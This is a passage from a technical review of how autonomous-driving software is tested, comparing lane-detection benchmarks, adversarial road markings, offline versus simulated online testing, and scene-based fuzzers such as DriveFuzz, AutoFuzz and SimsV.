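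LanEvil++, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, focuses on such features. The team built road scenes in the CARLA driving simulator, then added 14 kinds of disturbance at five levels of severity. Each disturbed scene has an undisturbed counterpart, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the disturbance. The team trained seven detectors on 40,000 clean simulated images and tested them on 50,292 others. The table gives the average loss across the detectors in percentage points.

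| Disturbance | Includes | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic | Pedestrians, vehicles or bicycles over the lines | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | Streetlights, fences, rails, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Shadows reduce accuracy the most, and the team names them the most disruptive category, but reflections reduce F1 slightly more. Of the seven detectors, SCNN lost the least accuracy but the second most F1, possibly because small errors pushed many of its lines below the 85 per cent limit.

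These averages cover a wide range of severity. The mildest disturbances reduced accuracy by 2.5 points and the most severe by 19.1. Combining two disturbances had a smaller effect, raising GANet's average accuracy loss from 7.5 points to 8.9 in a trial with 100 images per combination. Adding more disturbances to an image may therefore reveal less than making one disturbance stronger.

The results come from a simulator and may not hold on real roads. A LaneATT detector trained on TuSimple had an F1 score of 96.8 on TuSimple's test images but 48.3 on LanEvil++. Further training on the simulated images raised its LanEvil++ score to 62.9. The disturbances account for some of the gap, but the change from real to simulated roads clearly also lowered the score.

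Zhang and colleagues then used the detectors' failures to improve them. Their program finds regions of difficult images where the network's attention does not match the labelled lines and blends these regions into the training images. This raised accuracy by 4.23 points on average for LaneATT and UFLD, compared with 1.24 for other training methods. The program relies on information about where in the image the network is responding, which DeepTest's averaging removes.

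### Small road markings and a production car

In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues at Tencent's Keen Security Lab, The Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Pennsylvania State University showed that a false lane line can also mislead a production car, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot software from 2018. They first edited camera images to find markings that a person would hardly notice but the software would report as a lane line. They then put matching stickers on a road and checked whether the car's camera and software responded in the same way.

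It did so in both bright and dark surroundings. In the final test, the car drove in auto-steer mode at an average of more than 40 km/h through a crossroads where the real lines stopped. With nobody touching the controls, it misidentified the markings as a lane line and swerved along them into the oncoming lane, ending 5.1 metres from its correct path.

Jing and colleagues attribute the failure to an oversensitive detector, because it responded to marks much smaller than any real lane line. Tesla confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour and said that drivers must pay full attention while auto-steer is on, but did not mention a plan to fix the problem. The study covers one model with software that is now eight years old, and the researchers chose the markings to cause an error, so it does not show how often ordinary stains and cracks mislead a current car.

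A fuzzer's oracle would have flagged the false line as an error, because adding a small mark to the road does not move the real lines and so should not change the output. But the usual fuzzers have no mutation that adds such a mark. DeepTest's rain effect draws streaks over the whole image, but none of its mutations puts a line-shaped mark on the road.

Neuron coverage might not help even if the fuzzer had such a mutation. In the small map with a real line on the left, the average is 1. If a faint mark on the right adds three entries of 1, the average rises to 1.2. If the real line has already pushed the neuron over the threshold, this increase adds no coverage. The fuzzer will discard the image unless the mark activates some other neuron that was not yet covered. Jing and colleagues avoided this problem because their search directly measured the false line in the detector's output.

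### Benchmark scores and sideways drift

A fuzzer that counts missed points or lines will find errors that vary greatly in importance. Sato and Chen point out that TuSimple's accuracy metric gives distant points the same weight as near ones, although near points matter more for steering. The metric also treats all lane lines equally, although missing a line of the car's own lane can send it the wrong way and missing the far line of the next lane may have no effect.

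To measure the effect on driving, the researchers labelled 2,000 frames from 100 one-second clips and simulated a car that steers by the detected lines. The simulation used OpenPilot's steering controller and redrew the camera picture as the car moved. Their measure is the largest distance between the car and the lane centre:

drift = max |L − C|, over one second

L is the car's sideways position and C is that of the lane centre. The tests covered four detectors, all trained on the TuSimple dataset, on ordinary roads and on roads with a patch designed to mislead them.

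| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Drift | Accuracy with patch | F1 with patch | Drift with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.72 m |

The scores are a poor guide to choosing between these detectors. On ordinary roads, SCNN is 15 points more accurate than PolyLaneNet, but the car drifts one centimetre further with SCNN. With the patch, PolyLaneNet has the lowest F1 and the least drift. In Sato and Chen's examples, the patch bends SCNN's lines heavily, while PolyLaneNet's stay roughly parallel to the real ones.

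Sato and Chen also draw a stronger conclusion, that improvements in the benchmark scores may have made driving worse. They base it on the negative correlations between score and drift across the clips, which lie between −0.55 and −0.65 for every detector on ordinary roads. But drift is a distance, and less of it is better, so a negative correlation means that the car tends to drift less in clips where the detector scores higher.

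Other results in the study support this reading. When the researchers measured detection errors in metres, larger errors went with more drift. When they trained PolyLaneNet further on roads like those in the test, its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 and its drift fell from 20 to 13 centimetres.

With the patch, the link between accuracy and drift largely disappears. The correlations range from −0.27 to 0.08, and only two of the four are statistically significant. The ranking of detectors also changed after the further training, with SCNN drifting slightly less than PolyLaneNet on the altered roads (52 centimetres against 54).

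Sato and Chen also propose a measure that needs less computation and that a fuzzer could use. The simulated car follows the detected lines for one frame and the true lane centre afterwards, and its largest deviation is divided by the number of frames. On ordinary roads, the measure's average correlation with drift is 0.59, no stronger than that of plain accuracy, which averages −0.60. With the patch, the measure's correlation rises to 0.95, partly because the measure and the drift are calculated with the same simulated car and controller. Even so, an oracle of this kind could help a fuzzer distinguish errors that would move the car from errors in lines that hardly affect it.

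A search found no direct reply to Sato and Chen. The closest later work is *LSM* (2024), which proposes a safety score based on how far a detection error would push the car sideways and what it might then hit. It reports that ordinary scores agree with safety in most scenarios but can mislead in some. This finding fits the corrected reading of Sato and Chen's correlations better than their own conclusion does. In related work on planners, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the usual distance error and driving performance in simulation.

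## Testing one network and testing the whole driving system

Sato and Chen had to connect a lane detector to a simulated car to find out which lane-detection errors matter. Neuron-coverage-guided fuzzing uses no simulated car and evaluates each output of one network separately. But a driving system combines several networks with ordinary program code, and its outputs affect what its sensors record next.

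### Why the method stays with single tasks

For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed developers from ten companies and surveyed 100 people who had worked on driving systems. All ten interviewees and 69 per cent of the survey respondents worked on systems with separate modules. The other 31 per cent worked on end-to-end models, which use one network to turn sensor data into driving commands. More than half of the respondents worked at universities or research institutes, so the shares at carmakers may be different.

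In a system with separate modules, perception and prediction rely heavily on neural networks, while planning and control usually consist of ordinary program code. A planner without neurons has no neuron coverage to measure, and measuring its code coverage instead hardly helps. Kim and colleagues, who built the whole-system fuzzer DriveFuzz, measured code coverage for six hours while fuzzing Autoware, an open-source driving system. Coverage soon levelled off at about 32 per cent, partly because the remaining code included graphics code and alternative controllers that the car never used. It did not rise further even when the car drove through new parts of the map, collided with things and broke speed limits.

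Even where a driving system has neurons, they may belong to several networks. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, detects obstacles with one network for lidar data and another for camera images. If a tester pooled their neurons into one coverage percentage, it would mostly reflect the larger network, as with the parts of Rambo. Separate scores avoid this, but then the tester has to decide how to weigh a newly covered neuron in one network against one in the other.

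The oracle also depends on the task. A tester can compare a detected lane line with a label, but a planner has no single correct path to compare its output with, because a car behind a stopped lorry may correctly wait or overtake. DeepTest's assumption that fog should leave the output almost unchanged fails for the whole driving system, because a careful driver slows down in fog.

Most systems also need more input than altered photographs. In the survey by Lou and colleagues, only 8 per cent of respondents said their systems used road images alone, and over 68 per cent said theirs used at least three of four common sensors (cameras, lidar, radar and satellite positioning). If a fuzzer adds a pedestrian to the camera image, it has to add matching points to the lidar data, or the test will mostly measure how the system handles contradictory sensor data. Lou and colleagues knew of no technique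 that could make such changes consistently across sensors.

### What changes when the network steers

Offline testing runs a network on fixed images. In online testing, the network drives a real or simulated car, so each output affects the next input. Their results can differ because a car's position depends on the whole series of steering angles, while an offline score usually treats each angle separately.

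Suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles drives along a straight road at 36 km/h, and a network sets its steering angle 20 times a second. Suppose also that the wheels turn instantly and nothing corrects the car's course. The table shows three kinds of error over two seconds, or 40 images.

| Error in the steering angle | Mean squared error, in square degrees | Distance off course after two seconds |
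|---|---|---|
| 10° to the left in the first image, then none | 2.5 | 0.62 m |
| 1° to the left in every image | 1.0 | 1.25 m |
| 1° alternately to the left and right | 1.0 | 0.03 m |

The constant and alternating errors have the same offline score, but the constant error takes the car forty times as far off course. A fuzzer that reported any steering angle off by more than 3.4 degrees, the stricter reading of DeepTest's limit for Chauffeur, would report only the single large error. It would miss the constant error in all 40 images, although that error does the most harm here.

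In practice, the camera images show that the car has moved, and the network can steer back. If it adds 2 degrees of correction for every metre off centre, and its steering is otherwise stable, the car with the constant error settles half a metre from the centre. The car with the brief error returns to the centre. But this feedback can also make an error grow. The Udacity recordings come from human drivers, who seldom stray far from the middle of the lane, so a network trained on them has had few images taken from a car drifting off the road. A small steering error may move the car to a position where the network makes a larger one.

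In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of testing on steering networks from the Udacity competition, including Chauffeur. In offline tests, they measured how far the predicted steering angles were from the correct ones over a sequence of images. In online tests, they let the networks steer a simulated car and measured how far it strayed from the centre of the lane. Offline testing missed many of the safety violations that occurred online, but large offline errors always led to severe violations in the simulator.

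In these experiments, a bad offline result therefore reliably warned of unsafe driving, but a good one was only weak evidence of safe driving. The warning may be less reliable when it comes from a fuzzer like DeepTest, which reports errors on individual images, because Haq and colleagues assessed errors over sequences of images. A 10-degree error in one image of a 40-image sequence raises the average error by only a quarter of a degree.

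Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated and extended the comparison in *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, adding a small radio-controlled car. They found better agreement between offline and online failures when the offline images came from just before the failure, looked similar to what the car saw, and had accurate labels. So some of the disagreement comes from the choice of offline images. A fuzzer that selects images for coverage does not meet these conditions, because it has no information about where the car is about to fail.

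### Fuzzing the scene instead of the image

Whole-system fuzzers use the same loop as a code fuzzer, but the seed is a traffic scene in a simulator, and a mutation might move a parked car or add a pedestrian. The simulator generates data for every sensor it supports from the same scene, which keeps the data consistent across sensors. These fuzzers use measures of how the car drives instead of neuron coverage.

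ASF, the fuzzer by Hu and colleagues, rewards new trajectories. It divides the driving area into one-metre squares and records which ones the car crosses. If a mutated scene makes the car enter a square it had not reached before, ASF keeps the scene for further mutation. ASF treats a collision as ordinary fuzzers treat a program crash, but only if the driving system was at fault, which it determines from the positions and movements before the impact.

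Hu and colleagues tried this on Apollo in one scene with an intersection. The scene's driving area was about 124 by 62 metres, or some 7,700 one-metre squares, many of which a car would never enter. They changed only the positions of the surrounding vehicles and ran each fuzzer 40 times.

| Fuzzer | Guidance | Result in 40 runs | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No risky scene | 8.92 m |
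| AV-Fuzzer | Distance to other vehicles and obstacles | One near-collision | 3.57 m |
| ASF | New squares | Two collisions, one near-collision | Contact |

In one of the collisions, stationary vehicles blocked Apollo in front and to the right, so it planned to borrow the lane on the left. The car crossed a solid double yellow line towards oncoming traffic and hit a traffic cone at 11 km/h. A perfect lane detector would not have prevented this, because the planner did not check whether the type of line between the lanes allowed crossing.

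The experiment used one scene and no repeated trials, so the difference between three risky cases and one could be luck. Trajectory coverage also shares several weaknesses of neuron coverage. It depends on an arbitrary square size, and if a car crosses the same squares first at 30 km/h and then at 60, the second run adds no coverage. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that new trajectories do not necessarily lead to collisions. They suspect that AV-Fuzzer did worse because it got stuck on its near-collision, which small changes could not make more dangerous.

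DriveFuzz, by Kim and colleagues, searches for bad driving rather than new driving behavior. Its seeds are 40 routes on the CARLA simulator's maps, with sunny weather and no other traffic. In each cycle, the fuzzer adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle to the scene, then tries several mutations of the new object or the weather. If none causes a violation, it keeps the version with the worst driving and adds another object.

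For each run without a violation, the program calculates

score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/d)

A, B and T are the numbers of simulation frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turns. Braking counts as hard from 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity. O and U are the numbers of frames in which the car turns more sharply (oversteer) or less sharply (understeer) than the driver intends because its tyres lose grip. In the last term, d is the smallest distance in metres between the car and any other road user, and c is a constant that the tester chooses.

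With c = 1, a run with three frames of hard braking, two of hard turning and a smallest distance of half a metre scores −(3 + 2 + 2) = −7. A smooth run that comes no closer than four metres to anyone scores −0.25. DriveFuzz would continue with the first scene because a slight change could turn a near miss into a collision.

The oracle is separate from this score. It reports any collision, speeding, crossing into another lane, running a red light, or standing still for 60 seconds without a good reason. To check it, Kim and colleagues deliberately caused each of the five violations 100 times. The oracle caught 496 of the 500 and missed four lane violations because of a known fault in CARLA's sensor. The researchers limit other vehicles to about 20 miles per hour and pedestrians to 6, and start all road users some distance apart, so that the fuzzer cannot cause a collision just by putting a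 pedestrian right in front of the car.

To measure the benefit of the score, the researchers fuzzed Autoware from the same starting scene for six hours at a time, three times with the score and three times without. On average, DriveFuzz found 19 violations with the score and 10 without. DeepTest lacks this comparison of the same mutations with and without guidance. Guidance produced more failures in the same time, but the 19 violations came from three bugs, one of which the starting scene had already revealed, so it is unclear whether guidance finds more separate bugs.

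*Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) presents another fuzzer, AutoFuzz, which trains a small network on the scenes tried so far to predict whether a new one will cause a violation unlike the earlier ones. AutoFuzz runs the most promising candidates and uses the network's gradients to push the less certain ones towards a violation. DeepXplore uses the gradients of the driving network itself, whereas AutoFuzz needs no access to the driving system's internals. AutoFuzz found on average 10 to 39 per cent more distinct violations per scenario than the best alternative. Two violations count as distinct if their scenes differ by more than a threshold set by the user, so the same mistake can count several times.

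### Where the faults were

DriveFuzz found 34 bugs in a week of running. Autoware had 17 new bugs and one that was already known, Behavior Agent (a driving program that comes with CARLA) had 13, and the simulator had three. Developers had confirmed ten of the 34 by the time of publication. The new bugs in the two driving systems were spread across all their layers.

| Layer | Autoware | Behavior Agent |
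|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 0 |
| Perception | 6 | 2 |
| Planning | 8 | 9 |
| Control | 2 | 2 |

More than half of the 30 bugs are planning bugs. Kim and colleagues attribute 22 of the 30 to faulty program logic, six to missing features, two to badly chosen settings, and none to what a network had learned. Even some of the perception bugs were ordinary software errors. Autoware, for example, detected traffic lights but failed to label them in a way that let the car react. Neuron coverage records activity inside a network, so it would have helped little in finding such bugs.

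Testing modules one at a time can miss two kinds of fault in particular. In the first, perception works but a later module fails to act on its output. When another vehicle cut in front of the Autoware car, the lidar detected it and perception identified it correctly, but the planner did not issue a stop command. Image tests of the perception network would not have revealed this fault.

In the other kind, two modules each do something defensible, but the combination is dangerous. Autoware's perception measures the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, as though the car were a point. The planner also ignores the car's size when it checks whether the obstacle blocks the path. On a bend, the corner of the bumper can then hit an obstacle that both modules had taken into account. In the tested scene, this happened only if the obstacle stood between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the car's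 starting position, a range of 66 centimetres.

A steering fault can also lead to a perception failure, because the car's position determines what its sensors record. Autoware steers towards a point some distance ahead on its path, and its default settings put this point too far away for sharp right turns at low speed. The car therefore cuts the corner and drives over the kerb. Perception then fails to recognise the fences and street lights in the way, and the car hits them. An offline test set would be unlikely to contain these views, because a car that stays on the road never records them.

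The bug counts do not prove that perception networks are safer than planners. Kim and colleagues could find only the faults that their scenes triggered, and CARLA's simulated roads may be easier to interpret than real ones. A simulator can also make perception look worse than it is. LaneATT's F1 score fell by half when Zhang and colleagues tested the network on simulated scenes instead of real photographs.

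### Comparing the scene fuzzers

Claims that one scene fuzzer beats another are hard to check because each team chooses its own starting scenes and its own definition of failure. Yang, Zhou and Chen list these differences in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. To detect red-light running, DriveFuzz checks whether the car's speed drops below 0.1 when it enters the area controlled by the light, while AutoFuzz checks whether the rear of the car crosses the stop line after the light turns red. A car that rolls slowly up to the line and stops there could fail DriveFuzz's test and pass AutoFuzz's.

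The limit for a car that is stuck also varies, from 20 seconds in DriveFuzz to 30 in ScenarioFuzz and 60 in TM-Fuzzer. If a car waits 40 seconds behind a delivery van, only TM-Fuzzer would let it pass. (Kim and colleagues give 60 seconds for DriveFuzz in their own paper, so the released program may differ from the version they described.)

Yang and colleagues gave five fuzzers the same starting scenes and the same six violation detectors, then ran them for more than 500 hours on Autoware and two end-to-end systems, InterFuser and LMDrive. The number of violations a fuzzer found depended on the starting scene, even among scenes on the same map. Comparisons based on one scene, like the one between ASF and AV-Fuzzer, are therefore weaker evidence. Similarly, in the FuzzInsight results, the choice of seeds mattered more than the choice of coverage criterion.

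The team also compared two kinds of coverage. The share of the map's waypoints that the cars visited was a useful measure of how varied a fuzzer's scenes were, and the team recommends using it to supplement the number of distinct violations. It resembles ASF's trajectory coverage, but here it was used to evaluate the fuzzers after they had run. Code coverage did not distinguish the fuzzers from one another, even on Autoware, which has plenty of conventional code. Yang and colleagues say this is because none of the fuzzers is designed to reach new code.

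### The case for testing components

Testing the whole driving system is slow. An average DriveFuzz run takes 150 seconds, so one simulator can complete about 144 runs in six hours. Simulation takes up 94 per cent of that time, so a faster fuzzer would save at most 6 per cent. A code fuzzer running at the recommended 500 executions a second would complete 75,000 executions in the time of one DriveFuzz run. DeepXplore, which tests networks without running the whole driving system, needed about a second for each error it found.

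Testers also learn little about the cause of a collision from the collision itself. To find each cause, Kim and colleagues replayed the recorded data and checked by hand whether the sensors had read the scene correctly, perception had interpreted it correctly, the planner had found a feasible path and the controller had issued suitable commands. By contrast, if a lane detector misses a line in a labelled photograph, the tester knows at once which module failed.

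A test of the whole system can also miss a fault that a component test would expose. If the camera network misses a pedestrian but the lidar network detects them, the car stops and the run counts as a success. The camera network's weakness remains and may cause a collision when rain disturbs the lidar. Component tests can also use real photographs, which contain dirt, glare and worn paint that a simulator may render badly or not at all.

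The clearest example of a fault that DriveFuzz's guidance could miss is in lane detection. Kim and colleagues concede that if someone painted a false curved lane on a straight road, the car might follow it smoothly onto the pavement. The car would not brake hard or skid, and perhaps nobody would be nearby, so the driving score would stay close to zero. The Tesla that Jing and colleagues tested similarly followed their stickers into the oncoming lane.

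The oracle would probably still report the car once it left its lane, but the fuzzer would have trouble finding a scene where that happens. A scene in which the car starts to follow a false line but corrects itself scores no worse than ordinary driving, so the score gives the fuzzer no basis for keeping the scene and making the line more convincing. DriveFuzz also has no mutation that paints lines on the road. A test of the lane detector alone would catch the false line in the first image. Kim and colleagues suggest extending the score to penalise departures from the planned route. This would help if the route comes from a map, but not if it comes from the detected lines.

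### Neuron coverage inside a complete system

The two approaches can be combined. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) ran Apollo 7.0 in a simulator and used neuron coverage from its two obstacle-detection networks to guide the choice of scenes. Their fuzzer, SimsV, adds, removes, swaps, moves or turns obstacles, or changes their speed. It keeps a new scene that activates neurons the parent scene did not, using an activation threshold of 0.1.

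The simulator solves the oracle problem for perception because it contains the true position of every obstacle. SimsV matches each detected obstacle with the nearest suitable one in the simulation and calculates precision and recall for every frame. It can then keep the car driving to test whether a missed obstacle has consequences.

Apollo receives about ten frames a second from each sensor, and calculating neuron coverage took so long that Apollo would have dropped some of them. The researchers therefore slowed the simulator to a fifth of its normal speed. A batch of 300 runs took about eight hours, or 96 seconds per five-second run.

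Neuron coverage gave the search little guidance, rising only from 81 to 83 per cent in the lidar network over 300 scenes. Pham and colleagues also ran the search with a more direct goal, maximising the average number of obstacles that Apollo failed to detect. The coverage-guided search placed most obstacles to the left of the car, while the other search scattered them on all sides. They conclude that maximising neuron coverage does not increase the number of missed obstacles. This is one of the few tests of whether higher coverage exposes more failures in a complete driving system, although it compares two kinds of guidance and has no unguided search as a baseline.

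SimsV found many perception errors. With camera and lidar combined, the median recall was 0.6, so Apollo missed at least four in ten obstacles in half of the runs. Pham and colleagues write six in ten, which appears to be a mistake. In a typical run, Apollo detected a car in 80 per cent of the frames but a pedestrian in only 30 per cent.

Far fewer of these errors led to accidents. The researchers picked suspicious scenes from 1,200 runs, extended them to 45 seconds and reported 11 with bad outcomes, though the cases they describe add up to 13: eight collisions, one needless stop and four in which the car missed its destination. These figures do not give an accident rate, because the researchers did not extend the remaining runs. They show that a count of perception errors is, by itself, of little use for predicting how the car will drive.

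One of the collisions shows why the timing of missed detections matters. Apollo detected a pedestrian when it first planned its path, then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path without them during that gap. In the four seconds before the crash, it detected the pedestrian in 45 per cent of the frames. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, and the car braked too late. The missed frames might have been harmless if they had not coincided with a new plan, but a test on separate images would give the same detection rate either way.

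Other collisions had simpler causes. Apollo drove into a deer that it never detected during the turn, but avoided the collision when the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height. A component test with pictures of deer would have found this fault much faster.

SimsV covers obstacles but not lane lines. The same approach could work for a lane detector, since the simulator also has the true positions of the lines. A tester could search for scenes with large errors in the detected lines, then continue each simulation to see which errors make the car leave its lane. The evidence from Apollo suggests guiding the search by the detection error itself, which takes less work to record than neuron coverage and is closer to what the tester wants to find.

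*MoDitector* (2025) searches for scenes in which a chosen module causes the system to fail, using a separate oracle for each module. This still tests the car as it drives, but makes the fault easier to locate.

### Driving systems built as one network

An end-to-end system, which drives with one large network, seems to remove the main obstacle. It has no separate non-neural planner, so the tester can record activations all the way from the camera to the driving output. The steering networks in DeepTest were early and very limited systems of this kind, as they controlled neither speed nor braking. In 2021, the developers whom Lou and colleagues interviewed considered end-to-end models less suitable for complicated traffic and prone to failing on unfamiliar roads, but newer designs are much more capable.

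The remaining difficulties do not depend on the number of networks. Most situations still have several acceptable responses, so the oracle problem is as hard as it is for a separate planner. The system's outputs also still change what it sees next, so offline and online results can differ. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), for example, found a lack of correlation between the two.

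A single end-to-end network can make neuron coverage harder to interpret. LMDrive uses a large language model to follow instructions such as "turn left at the junction". The language model has far more neurons than the parts that process the road, so it would dominate a pooled coverage percentage. The tester would have to pick out the layers that matter for lanes, and there may be none that deal with lanes alone. A separate lane detector outputs lines that a tester can check, but an end-to-end system may output only a path. The tester then has to guess whether a bad path began with a missed line, as with the steering networks.

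A driving system may also include more than a single network. InterFuser, for instance, passes its network's results to a conventional safety controller that restricts what the car may do. The controller can prevent an accident after a perception error, or it can contain a bug, and neuron coverage would not reveal either.

Scene fuzzers, however, transfer to these systems with few changes, because they only need to control the scene and observe the car. Yang and colleagues ran the same five fuzzers on InterFuser and LMDrive as on Autoware. Retraining on the failures can also improve the network. AutoFuzz found violations by observing the car's behaviour, without recording any of the controller's neurons. When Zhong and colleagues retrained a learned driving controller on those violations, the number of violations fell by 75 to 100 per cent.
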